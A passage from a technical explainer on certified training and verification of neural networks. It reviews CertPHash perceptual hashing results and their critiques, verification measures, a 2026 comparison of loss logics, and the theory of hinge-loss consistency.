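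As printed, the collision loss averages the distances over pairs of images before applying the hinge. If two pairs have lower bounds on distance of 1 and 9 and δ is 4, the average is 5 and the loss is zero, although the first pair may collide. Applying the hinge to each pair first gives losses of 3 and 0, so the first pair still contributes to training.

The printed formula also adds the same change to both images, while an attacker changes only one. Suppose the hash is the value of a single pixel, which is 0.2 in one image and 0.8 in the other, and δ is 0.55. Adding the same amount to both leaves the distance at 0.6, so the loss is zero. But lowering only the second pixel to 0.7 reduces the distance to 0.5 and causes a collision. IBP would avoid this mistake if it bounded each hash separately. With ε = 0.1, it would give ranges of 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, which are 0.4 apart at their closest.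 Linear bounds that track the shared change could reproduce the mistake.

The equations alone are not enough to determine what the software does. The artifact appendix by Yang and colleagues, a guide to running their code, includes a sample training log with separate entries for the two regularisers but none for the collision loss. Anyone reusing the method should check the code to see whether the hinge is applied before the average and whether the two images change independently.

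After training, the evasion check tests the requirement directly by bounding the hash over the ball and comparing the result with the hash of the original image. The collision check uses a method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) that encloses all the inputs that could produce a given set of outputs. For each test image, it encloses every input whose hash would match that image's hash. Two images count as a potential collision if their enclosures overlap.

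Together, the two checks can prove the collision requirement. If b passes the evasion check, every z in its ball has a hash that matches b's, so z is in b's enclosure. If a's enclosure does not overlap with b's, z cannot match a.

This argument needs enclosures that cover all possible images. To get tight bounds, Yang and colleagues searched only inputs within 96/255 of each test image. Two such regions cannot overlap if any pixel differs by more than 192/255 between the test images, such as a pixel that is black in one and white in the other. Most pairs of handwritten digits have such a pixel, so they would pass this check regardless of the network, even if a slightly changed copy of one digit matched the other.

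### Results

The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Yang and colleagues shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels and paired them with PhotoDNA hashes. The handwritten digits came from MNIST and were paired with PDQ hashes. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test images for which the no-evasion requirement was verified.

| Training | COCO, ε = 2/255 | COCO, ε = 4/255 | COCO, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 8/255 |
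|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 97.44 | 40.66 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CertPHash, ε = 1/255 | 100.00 | 93.93 | 79.51 | 0.00 |
| CertPHash, ε = 8/255 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.90 |

The paper's headline comparison is 100% no-evasion and 95% no-collision for CertPHash, against 0.01% and 0% for adversarial training. It combines evasion figures for COCO with collision figures for MNIST. The collision check required too much computation for networks larger than the four-layer one used for MNIST, so there is no collision proof for photographs. In the collision experiment, the limit of 8/255 applies only to training, and the check searches within 96/255.

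At PDQ's threshold of 90, the exact no-collision figure for CertPHash is 95.41%. If the software limited the search as described, most pairs of digits should have passed for any network, so the 0% for the other networks is hard to explain. The software may have counted collisions differently.

Yang and colleagues also attacked the networks, using changes large enough to defeat the ordinary network most of the time. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

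| Training | Evasion, COCO | Evasion, MNIST | Collision, COCO | Collision, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 99.12 | 89.75 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 68.80 | 19.60 | 21.73 | 56.99 |
| CertPHash, ε = 8/255 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 18.69 | 21.36 |

The evasion attacks on COCO changed pixels by up to about 9/255, slightly more than the proofs cover. They failed on 31% of images when used against the adversarially trained network, so that network's verified satisfaction of 0.01% partly reflects loose bounds. Against collisions on COCO, CertPHash was only three percentage points better than adversarial training.

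The collision attacks on MNIST succeeded against CertPHash in 21.36% of cases, with changes of about 13/255, far below the search limit of 96/255. Yet fewer than 5% of images had failed the collision check, so a high score on that check does not rule out collisions from small changes.

The certified networks remained useful as hashes. Yang and colleagues measured how well hash distance separates transformed copies from different images, using ROC-AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Over 16 harmless transformations of COCO images, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and Apple's NeuralHash 0.84. Some of this lead comes from training on rotations, crops and other transformations that were also in the test.

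The training set for a trial closer to real use contained 50,000 sexually explicit images and 50,000 celebrity portraits. The network trained with ε = 8/255 scored 0.911 on average, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash, and the verifier ruled out evasion at 8/255 for all 6,000 explicit test images. The network's score was lower for mirrored images, at 0.759 for horizontal flips and 0.716 for vertical flips.

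Without the collision loss, many different images matched. Adding it with a weight of 0.1 was enough to reduce these false matches, while a weight of 10 slightly lowered the share of transformed copies that the network recognised. The regularisers raised that share by about 20% for crops and 50% for horizontal flips. Training with up to five transformations per image instead of two made 4% to 10% of different images match.

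Certified training on COCO took 5.9 hours on one graphics processor, slightly less than the 6.5 hours for adversarial training. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, but judging by the timings, it ran for only 40 epochs instead of 160. Per epoch, certified training took 27% longer than ordinary training.

### Later criticism

*RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, argues that CertPHash works poorly for PDQ and similar hashes, which turn coarse brightness patterns into bits. In the paper's tests, attackers who could only query the system flipped nearly as many bits with CertPHash as with plain PDQ. For attackers with full knowledge of the system, the paper compares its own method only with the plain hashes.

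Their more serious objection is that CertPHash makes little use of the available bits. They measured the entropy of each bit over 1,000 COCO images. A bit has an entropy of 1 if it is 1 for half of the images, and an entropy of 0 if it never changes. The average entropy was 1.00 for plain PDQ, 0.50 for CertPHash trained with ε = 2/255, and 0.43 with ε = 8/255.

These averages limit how far apart the hashes can be. A bit with entropy H differs between two randomly chosen images with probability at most H/2. The average entropy is 0.43, so two such images differ on average in at most 55 of the 256 bits, well within the match threshold of 90. The network has moved towards the useless solution in which every image has the same hash.

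Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem more directly in *Double Down on Defense*. They compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs and counted a match when at most 20% of the bits differed. The PDQ version of CertPHash matched every pair. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9%, so a harmless photograph would match about 59 entries on a list of 1,000. None of the six other hashing networks they tested matched more than 0.15% of pairs. The 20% rule is stricter than the original PDQ threshold of 90 bits (35%), so using that threshold would not reduce the PDQ version's matches. The PhotoDNA result might change with the original threshold of 1,800.

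The two critical papers share several authors, and both promote competing defences. Neither states which images the PDQ version was trained on. Yang and colleagues report PDQ results only for handwritten digits, and a network trained on digits could easily give all photographs similar hashes. Yang and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to either paper.

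## Checking whether the trained network meets the requirement

Engineers freeze the weights and test the requirement around images that the network has not seen. A training loss close to zero does not prove that the network meets the requirement, because the loss covers only training images and a weak search for violations underestimates it.

### Three measures

Casadio and colleagues define three measures, all based on a ball around each test image.

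| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction on random samples | average share of random points in the ball that meet the requirement | random points rarely hit a counterexample |
| Constraint security | share of images for which an attack finds no counterexample | a stronger attack may find one |
| Verified satisfaction | share of images for which a verifier proves that none exists | slow, and possible only for small networks |

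Random sampling provides very little evidence that an image classifier meets a robustness requirement. In tests that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues published in May 2026, an ordinary MNIST network gave the right class the highest logit at 94.0% of random points with ε = 0.2, but the verifier found a counterexample in every ball it checked.

On the same images, verified satisfaction is a lower bound on the true share that meets the requirement, and constraint security is an upper bound. The 2019 results for DL2 and the 2025 results for the drone controller measure constraint security, so they are upper bounds. Random sampling can give a higher or lower figure than constraint security, because it sometimes finds violations that an attack misses. In one of the 2026 tests, 3.2% of random points violated the requirement, so at least 3.2% of the balls contained a counterexample, but the attack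 found one in only 2.6%.

Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for the measure that Casadio and colleagues call "constraint security". Casadio and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" for a different measure, which is computed on random samples.

### What "unknown" means

The verifier Marabou takes the negated requirement and searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the box whose outputs violate the postcondition. For a ReLU network, it can split the search into cases that each fix every ReLU unit as on or off. The network is linear within each case, so linear programming can either find a counterexample or rule one out. If no case contains a counterexample, the requirement holds throughout the box.

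Thirty undecided units give about a billion cases. Marabou can rule out many of them together, but some queries still reach the time limit. The result is then "unknown", which doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement.

Suppose a verifier proves the requirement for 24.2% of images, finds counterexamples for 46.6%, and reaches no verdict on the remaining 29.2%. The true share of images that meet the requirement is then between 24.2% and 53.4%. A fair comparison of two networks needs both ends of this range.

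Even a perfect score applies only to the tested balls. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out that verifying a network around individual images gives no guarantee for unseen data.

### One formula for training and verification

A proof is useful only if the verifier checks the requirement the engineer had in mind during training. Vehicle, the specification language mentioned earlier, addresses this problem. As Affeldt and colleagues describe it, the engineer writes the property once, in a typed language, and the compiler translates it into both queries for a verifier and a loss function.

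The translation for verification can be very similar to the one for training. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a standard form for verifiers in which every property becomes "this output is at least zero". For a true class with logit y₀, two rivals with logits y₁ and y₂, and a margin m, an extra linear layer computes y₀ − y₁ − m and y₀ − y₂ − m, and another layer takes the smaller of the two. The result is the negative of the maximum violation, and taking the maximum violation is one way to translate "and" for training.

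Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used Vehicle to send queries to Marabou but computed their training losses with their own PyTorch package. An engineer with this kind of set-up can test whether the two programs are consistent by passing each counterexample from the verifier to the training code. If the code returns a penalty of zero, the programs differ in the formula, the pixel scaling or the network they use.

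### The 2026 comparison

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, the STL measure and four fuzzy logics. Their main results cover four requirements:

- **Logit threshold:** the true class's logit is at least 0.7 on MNIST or 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST.
- **Highest logit:** this is classification robustness, with ties allowed.
- **Clothing and footwear:** this is the requirement from the earlier attack tests, which compares the true class only with the opposite group.
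- **Exactly one:** for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

The last requirement uses 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Opposite faces are never visible together, so every photograph shows one face from each opposite pair. The appendix adds a weaker requirement, "not both", which only forbids reporting both faces of a pair.

The team trained each network for 100 epochs with five random seeds and did not tune the settings for individual logics. Marabou checked a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Verification still took almost nine days of computing time, compared with less than four for training.

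Each cell in the table gives accuracy, constraint security and verified satisfaction, in percent, averaged over the seeds. Each network is attacked using the logic it was trained with, or QLL for the ordinary network. The softness parameters, p for QLL and ν for the STL measure, are both set to 5.

| Requirement | Ordinary | DL2 | STL measure | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit threshold, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.6 / 19.3 / 2.0 | 97.6 / 100.0 / 24.2 | 97.5 / 100.0 / 93.4 | 97.5 / 100.0 / 93.4 |
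| Logit threshold, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 87.4 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 87.0 / 100.0 / 15.2 | 86.7 / 100.0 / 99.0 | 86.7 / 100.0 / 99.0 |
| Highest logit, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 97.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.1 / 70.4 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 68.5 / 0.0 | 96.1 / 67.7 / 46.0 |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 87.4 / 35.8 / 19.0 | 86.9 / 99.8 / 31.0 | 87.2 / 99.8 / 25.8 | 85.2 / 99.0 / 87.2 |
| Exactly one, dice, ε = 4/255 | 83.8 / 25.6 / 6.2 | 83.7 / 90.0 / 3.2 | 82.9 / 41.8 / 10.6 | 82.5 / 51.5 / 14.7 |
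| Not both, dice, ε = 4/255 | 83.8 / 56.5 / 12.4 | 83.7 / 95.9 / 13.5 | 83.8 / 97.1 / 73.5 | 82.9 / 95.6 / 69.7 |

For the highest-logit requirement on Fashion-MNIST, verified satisfaction was 23.2% with QLL and 0% with DL2, the STL measure and ordinary training.

An attack can greatly overstate how often a network meets the requirement. For the networks trained with fuzzy logics on MNIST, attacks based on the same logics found no counterexample to the highest-logit requirement for 92% to 95% of images. The QLL attack found counterexamples for at least 99.7% of images, and the verifier proved the requirement for none. In the earlier traffic-sign test by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, the network trained with Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic, met the condition on 99.39% of images, compared with 84.12% for DL2. They concluded that the best logic depends on the task, but reported no verified figures.

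For the clothing and footwear requirement, the paper's introduction gives QLL's verified satisfaction as 97.4%, while its main table gives 87.2%. Both figures are correct, but they come from different values of p. QLL reaches 97.4% for p = 1, 90.4% for p = 2, 87.2% for p = 5 and 88.0% for p = 10, so the introduction gives the best of the four results. The standard deviation across seeds is about 12 points for all but p = 1, so the ranking of the settings is uncertain. QLL's lead over DL2 and the STL measure is large for all four values of p.

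All the verified figures for this requirement are probably inflated. Two of Fashion-MNIST's ten classes, trousers and bags, are in neither group, so the formula does not constrain those images and every network satisfies it there. This would explain why the ordinary network scored exactly 19.0% with every seed. If 19% of the checked images are trousers and bags, verified satisfaction on the rest is 0% for ordinary training, 15% for DL2, 8% for the STL measure and 84% for QLL with p = 5.

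Only 68 dice photographs were left for testing, and the results vary widely between seeds. For "exactly one", QLL scored 14.7% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and the STL measure scored 10.6% with a standard deviation of 9.1, so the difference could be noise. For "not both", QLL reached 82.9% and the STL measure 82.4%, each at its best setting. The two also tie on the logit threshold. The paper's claim that QLL has substantially higher verified satisfaction than every competitor on every requirement is therefore too strong.

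### Clipped against signed comparisons

The logit threshold is the most informative test of the hinge because it is a single comparison, which DL2 clips and the other two logics do not. DL2's clipped version appears in a note to the paper's table of definitions, although according to the paper's discussion all three logics treat comparisons the same way. QLL and the STL measure use the same loss here, so their identical results count as only one experiment.

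Timeouts cannot explain the gap on MNIST. The example above gives the shares for DL2's networks, so at most 53.4% of their images can meet the requirement. For the networks trained on signed violations, at least 93.4% of images meet it, and the verifier found no counterexample for the rest. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap in verified satisfaction is 69 points, while the standard deviation across seeds is 10.3 points for DL2 and 9.4 for the signed loss. The gap on Fashion-MNIST is even larger, at 84 points.

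The attack results fit the team's explanation that clipping removes the gradient. DL2's own attack found no counterexamples on MNIST, although the verifier found them for 46.6% of the images it checked, so the clipped search missed violations that training should have corrected. But clipping also stops the weight updates when the search finds no violation, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the weaker search. Training on the hinge loss with images from a signed search would separate the two.

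Another, less flattering explanation for part of the gap is that the signed loss keeps rewarding a network for adding a constant to all its logits, the trick described earlier, while the hinge loss stops doing so once the logit reaches δ.

Such a shift does not affect the highest-logit requirement. Keeping the sign was not enough to help there, since the STL measure keeps it but had a verified satisfaction of 0% on both datasets. STL did slightly worse than DL2 for clothing and footwear, but far better on "not both". For some formulas, the way a logic combines comparisons therefore matters at least as much as clipping.

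DL2's 10.4% on the highest-logit requirement is also less reliable than it appears. The standard deviation across five seeds is 21.6 points, which is possible only if one network reached about 49% and the other four were close to zero.

All this evidence comes from very small networks. The image classifiers have two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by one hidden layer. The team chose this size to make verification feasible and calls the experiments "purely demonstrative".

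A margin m on the threshold should reduce the vanishing-gradient problem, but the 2026 comparison does not test DL2 with a margin. This could be tested directly by training with several values of m and verifying every network at the original δ. If vanishing gradients are the main cause of DL2's lower verified satisfaction, adding a margin should raise it towards that of the signed loss.

The comparison also includes verification in balls of half the training radius. For networks trained with DL2, verified satisfaction of the logit threshold rose from 24.2% to 95.6% on MNIST and from 15.2% to 85.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary networks reached only 66.6% and 41.0% at half the radius, so training with DL2 helped. Training for a larger ball than the one that matters is another way to leave slack, but these results do not show how much slack in the logit would help.

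### What a low average penalty leaves open

A low average loss can result from many tiny violations or a few large ones. The table compares three networks on ten images. The lead is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, at the worst point in the ball.

| Network | Worst lead | Average hinge | Average hinge with margin 1 | Images with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 on every image | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100% |
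| B | −0.1 on one image, 2 on nine | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 on every image | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

Without a margin, A and B have the same loss, although A fails on ten times as many images. With a margin of 1, every image whose worst lead is zero or less has a penalty, max(0, 1 − lead), of at least 1, so the share of failing images cannot exceed the average penalty. B's average penalty is 0.11, which means it can fail on at most 11% of images, and it fails on 10%.

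Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves that the share of failures is at most the average worst-case loss divided by φ(0), the loss at a lead of zero. This holds for any loss φ that never increases and tends to zero as the lead grows. The hinge with margin m has φ(0) = m. Without a margin, φ(0) is zero, so the bound would require dividing by zero, and network A is a counterexample to the bound with any other constant in place of φ(0).

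Capucci and colleagues call a loss sound if a low value guarantees that the network meets the requirement, and complete if a network that meets the requirement always has a low loss. If we judge by counting failures, the plain hinge is complete but not sound. Adding the margin makes it sound but no longer complete, because network C meets the requirement everywhere and still has a loss of 0.5.

The guarantee also needs the true worst penalty or an upper bound on it, and an attack gives only a lower bound. If the attack finds an average penalty of 0.03 when the true average is 0.08, the calculation gives a limit of 3% failures, although up to 8% are possible. Using a certified penalty makes the limit valid, but counting the images whose certified penalty is below 1 gives a tighter limit from the same numbers.

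### When minimising the hinge also minimises robust error

The bound is of little use when the loss cannot get close to zero, for example because the classes overlap. The relevant property is then consistency, which means that driving the average worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. Robust error is the share of inputs for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

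The hinge with margin 1 is consistent for ordinary classification but not for robust classification. In a small counterexample, ε = 0.1, the inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1 on a line, and a fair coin decides each label. A classifier gives a score of 0.01 everywhere except at 0, where the score is −0.01. A positive score means the positive class.

Every input is within 0.1 of a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. The worst penalty is 1.01 for each label. No classifier can have an average penalty below 1, because the penalties for the two labels add up to at least 2 at any point. Shrinking the scores from 0.01 towards zero brings the hinge loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of only 50%.

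This failure affects all convex losses. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that a loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when, with both labels equally likely, some score gives a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot meet this condition, because the average of its values at a and −a is never below its value at 0. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, shows that restricting the classifiers to linear models or networks with one hidden ReLU layer does not solve the problem. Even at the minimum of the worst-case hinge, any guarantee that covers all distributions must allow a robust error 50 percentage points above the best possible.

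Guarantees return under assumptions about the data:

- If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier with zero robust error exists. Frank proves that the robust error is then at most the worst-case hinge loss with margin 1.
- If the classes overlap but one label is clearly more likely at the inputs that an optimal attacker would choose, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess hinge loss. When the likelier label always has a probability of at least 75%, the constant is about 5.2. A hinge loss 0.01 above its minimum then means a robust error at most 5.2 percentage points above its own.
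- Some distributions without such a gap still have a weaker guarantee. For two strongly overlapping normal distributions with equal spread, it holds while ε is less than half the distance between their means, and fails from there on.

The condition is hard to check on the attacked inputs, and Frank notes that it can fail there even when it holds on the original data. This is another reason to keep ε below half the distance between the classes.

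Capping the hinge at 1 makes it consistent without any assumption about the data. The capped loss is min(1, max(0, 1 − lead/ρ)) for a positive constant ρ. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) had already proved its consistency for cases where zero robust error is possible. Frank cites a stronger result, that the excess robust error is never larger than the excess capped loss. But the capped loss is flat for every violated comparison, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't use it to correct the violation. The capped loss therefore suits the end of training better than the beginning.

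Consistency concerns the limit of training, so it does not establish which of two particular networks has the lower error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that a classifier with a lower loss can have a higher error. In the table above, B has a lower margin-1 loss than C but more violations. The choice between two trained networks should therefore rest on attacks and verification, not on their losses.

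### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The attack used in training finds nothing, but a signed attack finds many counterexamples | The clipped penalty gives the search no slope | Search with the signed violation and retrain |
| Attacks find nothing, but the verifier finds counterexamples | Weak attack, or two different formulas | Pass the verifier's counterexamples to the training code; if their penalties are positive, strengthen the attack |
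| Attacks find nothing, and most verdicts are "unknown" | The network is too hard to verify in the time allowed | Raise the time limit, use a smaller network or train on proved bounds |
| Verified satisfaction is high at ε/2 and low at ε | Too little slack in training | Add a margin or train with a larger ε |
| Verified satisfaction exceeds accuracy | The formula does not require the right class, or asks nothing of some images | Add pairwise comparisons and count the images that the formula covers |
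| Results match those of ordinary training | The penalty has no gradient or too little weight | Log the size of the penalty's gradient |
| The average penalty is tiny, but many images fail | Many violations just below the threshold | Add a margin and plot the penalties of individual images |
| A few images keep large penalties | Wrong labels, or overlapping balls from different classes | Inspect these images and reduce ε if the balls overlap |
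| Results differ widely between seeds | Unstable training | Report every seed and train more networks before ranking methods |
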